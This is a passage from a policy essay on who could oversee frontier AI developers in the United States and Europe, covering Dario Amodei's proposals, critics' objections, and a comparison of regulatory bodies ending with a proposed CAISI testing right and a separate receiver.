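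In June, Amodei had already called for an agency that could block or withdraw models, comparing it to the American aviation regulator (The Decoder, *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). The November plan also covers training and internal use. Under it, a new model could not help build its successors for 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

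David Sacks, the former White House adviser, called the proposals obvious "regulatory capture", in which an industry's leaders shape the rules to suit themselves. In August he had attacked the idea of a federal testing body as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) describes the concern that expensive rules would keep smaller companies out and protect the largest. Anthropic replies that the bills it has supported exempt smaller developers.

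An exemption helps a start-up but not a company just above the threshold, which would have to pay for tests and idle computers with much less revenue than Anthropic. It also doesn't stop large companies from influencing the standards. But large companies can also gain from secrecy. Masnick (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad* that in August the White House showed its unpublished testing framework to staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies. Companies that weren't invited had to guess what was in it.

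Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei had not explained how to control the officials who would hold the kill switch. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he called the regulator the plan's single point of failure. Having different bodies serve as tester and receiver would reduce this danger, as would the quick court review in California's plan.

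Others found Amodei's plan too weak. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks who would audit the risk assessments and what would stop a company from gaming them. He also thinks the evaluators now inside developers have less access than the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. Representative Greg Casar wants a ban on AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A ban would still need an authority able to find and stop forbidden training runs.

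### The candidates in December 2026

The table includes staff and budget figures where the governments have published them. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| Candidate | Mandate and resources | Technical skill | What it can compel | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Tests models under voluntary agreements; Congress gave its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024 | High, but the team is small | Nothing | Part of the Commerce Department; needs developers' consent |
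| Commerce's export control bureau | Licenses exports; about $191 million in 2025 | Knows chips better than models | Can block exports of a model and foreigners' access to it | Answers to the Commerce Secretary |
| Body modelled on FINRA | Would test models; funding undecided | Would recruit outside experts | Undecided | Industry might pay for it |
| Super Intelligence Force | Announced in October; no published budget or staff count found | Unknown | No published legal power found | Led by a member of the administration |
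| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models and does research; about £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff | Among the best in any government | Nothing | Part of a ministry; needs developers' consent |
| EU AI Office | Enforces EU rules on general-purpose models; over 125 staff | Growing; can appoint outside experts | Information, tests, safety measures and withdrawal from the EU market | Part of the European Commission |
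| New agency | Whatever the legislature decides | Would have to recruit | Whatever the law allows | Could have fixed terms and its own income |

The export control bureau has the strongest legal power of the existing American bodies, but it is poorly suited to this role. If Anthropic develops a way to check its users' nationality, another order like the one in June would leave a dangerous model available to Americans.

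The bureau's record on chips also raises doubts about its independence. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that agents investigated a major Nvidia customer for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure, and House Democrats are investigating.

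FINRA, the model for the July proposal, is an industry-funded body that regulates American securities brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body with a board of independent technical experts, according to Claims Journal. The administration had not decided how to fund its own version or what the SEC would do. FINRA has power over brokers because federal law requires most of them to join. Even so, in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked it from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI body would probably need a government agency to approve an urgent shutdown.

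On 4 October, President Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the Super Intelligence Force (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026). Clayton could coordinate agencies quickly and has access to secret intelligence. But companies would struggle to believe that a body so close to the President would treat his critics and allies equally.

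The UK institute and other organisations tested Claude Fable 5's safeguards before its release, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by thezvi in *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*. The institute's access to American models depends partly on the US government. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the secret American framework bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

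The EU AI Office has the clearest legal power of any candidate. Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the office, has been able to fine a developer that ignores its demands up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, the maximum would be about $2 billion at its recent rate of sales. But a developer could withdraw a model from Europe and keep running it in the United States. The office may also learn of incidents late. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, and attributes such gaps partly to uncertainty about which incidents the law covers.

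Congress could create a new agency, and Democrats will control both houses from January. According to Lau and colleagues, a business group has called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. A revised version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would add audits and incident reports. Neither proposal would create a receiver with the power to take over an AI developer.

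### Who could use each power today

The EU AI Office could order a model off the European market, and the export control bureau could cut off foreign users. None of the existing bodies could run a frontier developer, and none has a clear power to stop an American developer from training a model or using it internally. The EU office comes closest to directing a company, since it can require safety measures, but it could not send in its own managers.

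The United States would do best to give CAISI a legal right to test models and inspect security, and to create a small, separate receiver. CAISI could order a freeze of a few days, and a court would decide on any longer freeze. The receiver would take part in inspections and rehearsals but could take over a company only after the kind of findings that Title II requires.

Such a receiver might keep 80 permanent specialists at an average cost of $600,000 each. The total, $48 million a year, is nearly five times what Congress gave CAISI's predecessor in 2024. Even so, their pay might not match a leading developer's, and unlike the FDIC's staff, they would have no steady supply of small failures to learn from. The receiver would also need a reserve of engineers from cloud companies and universities, with security clearances and signed contracts already in place. Many of the best candidates would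 own shares in a developer or hope to work for one, so the law should bar them from working on takeovers of that company or its competitors.
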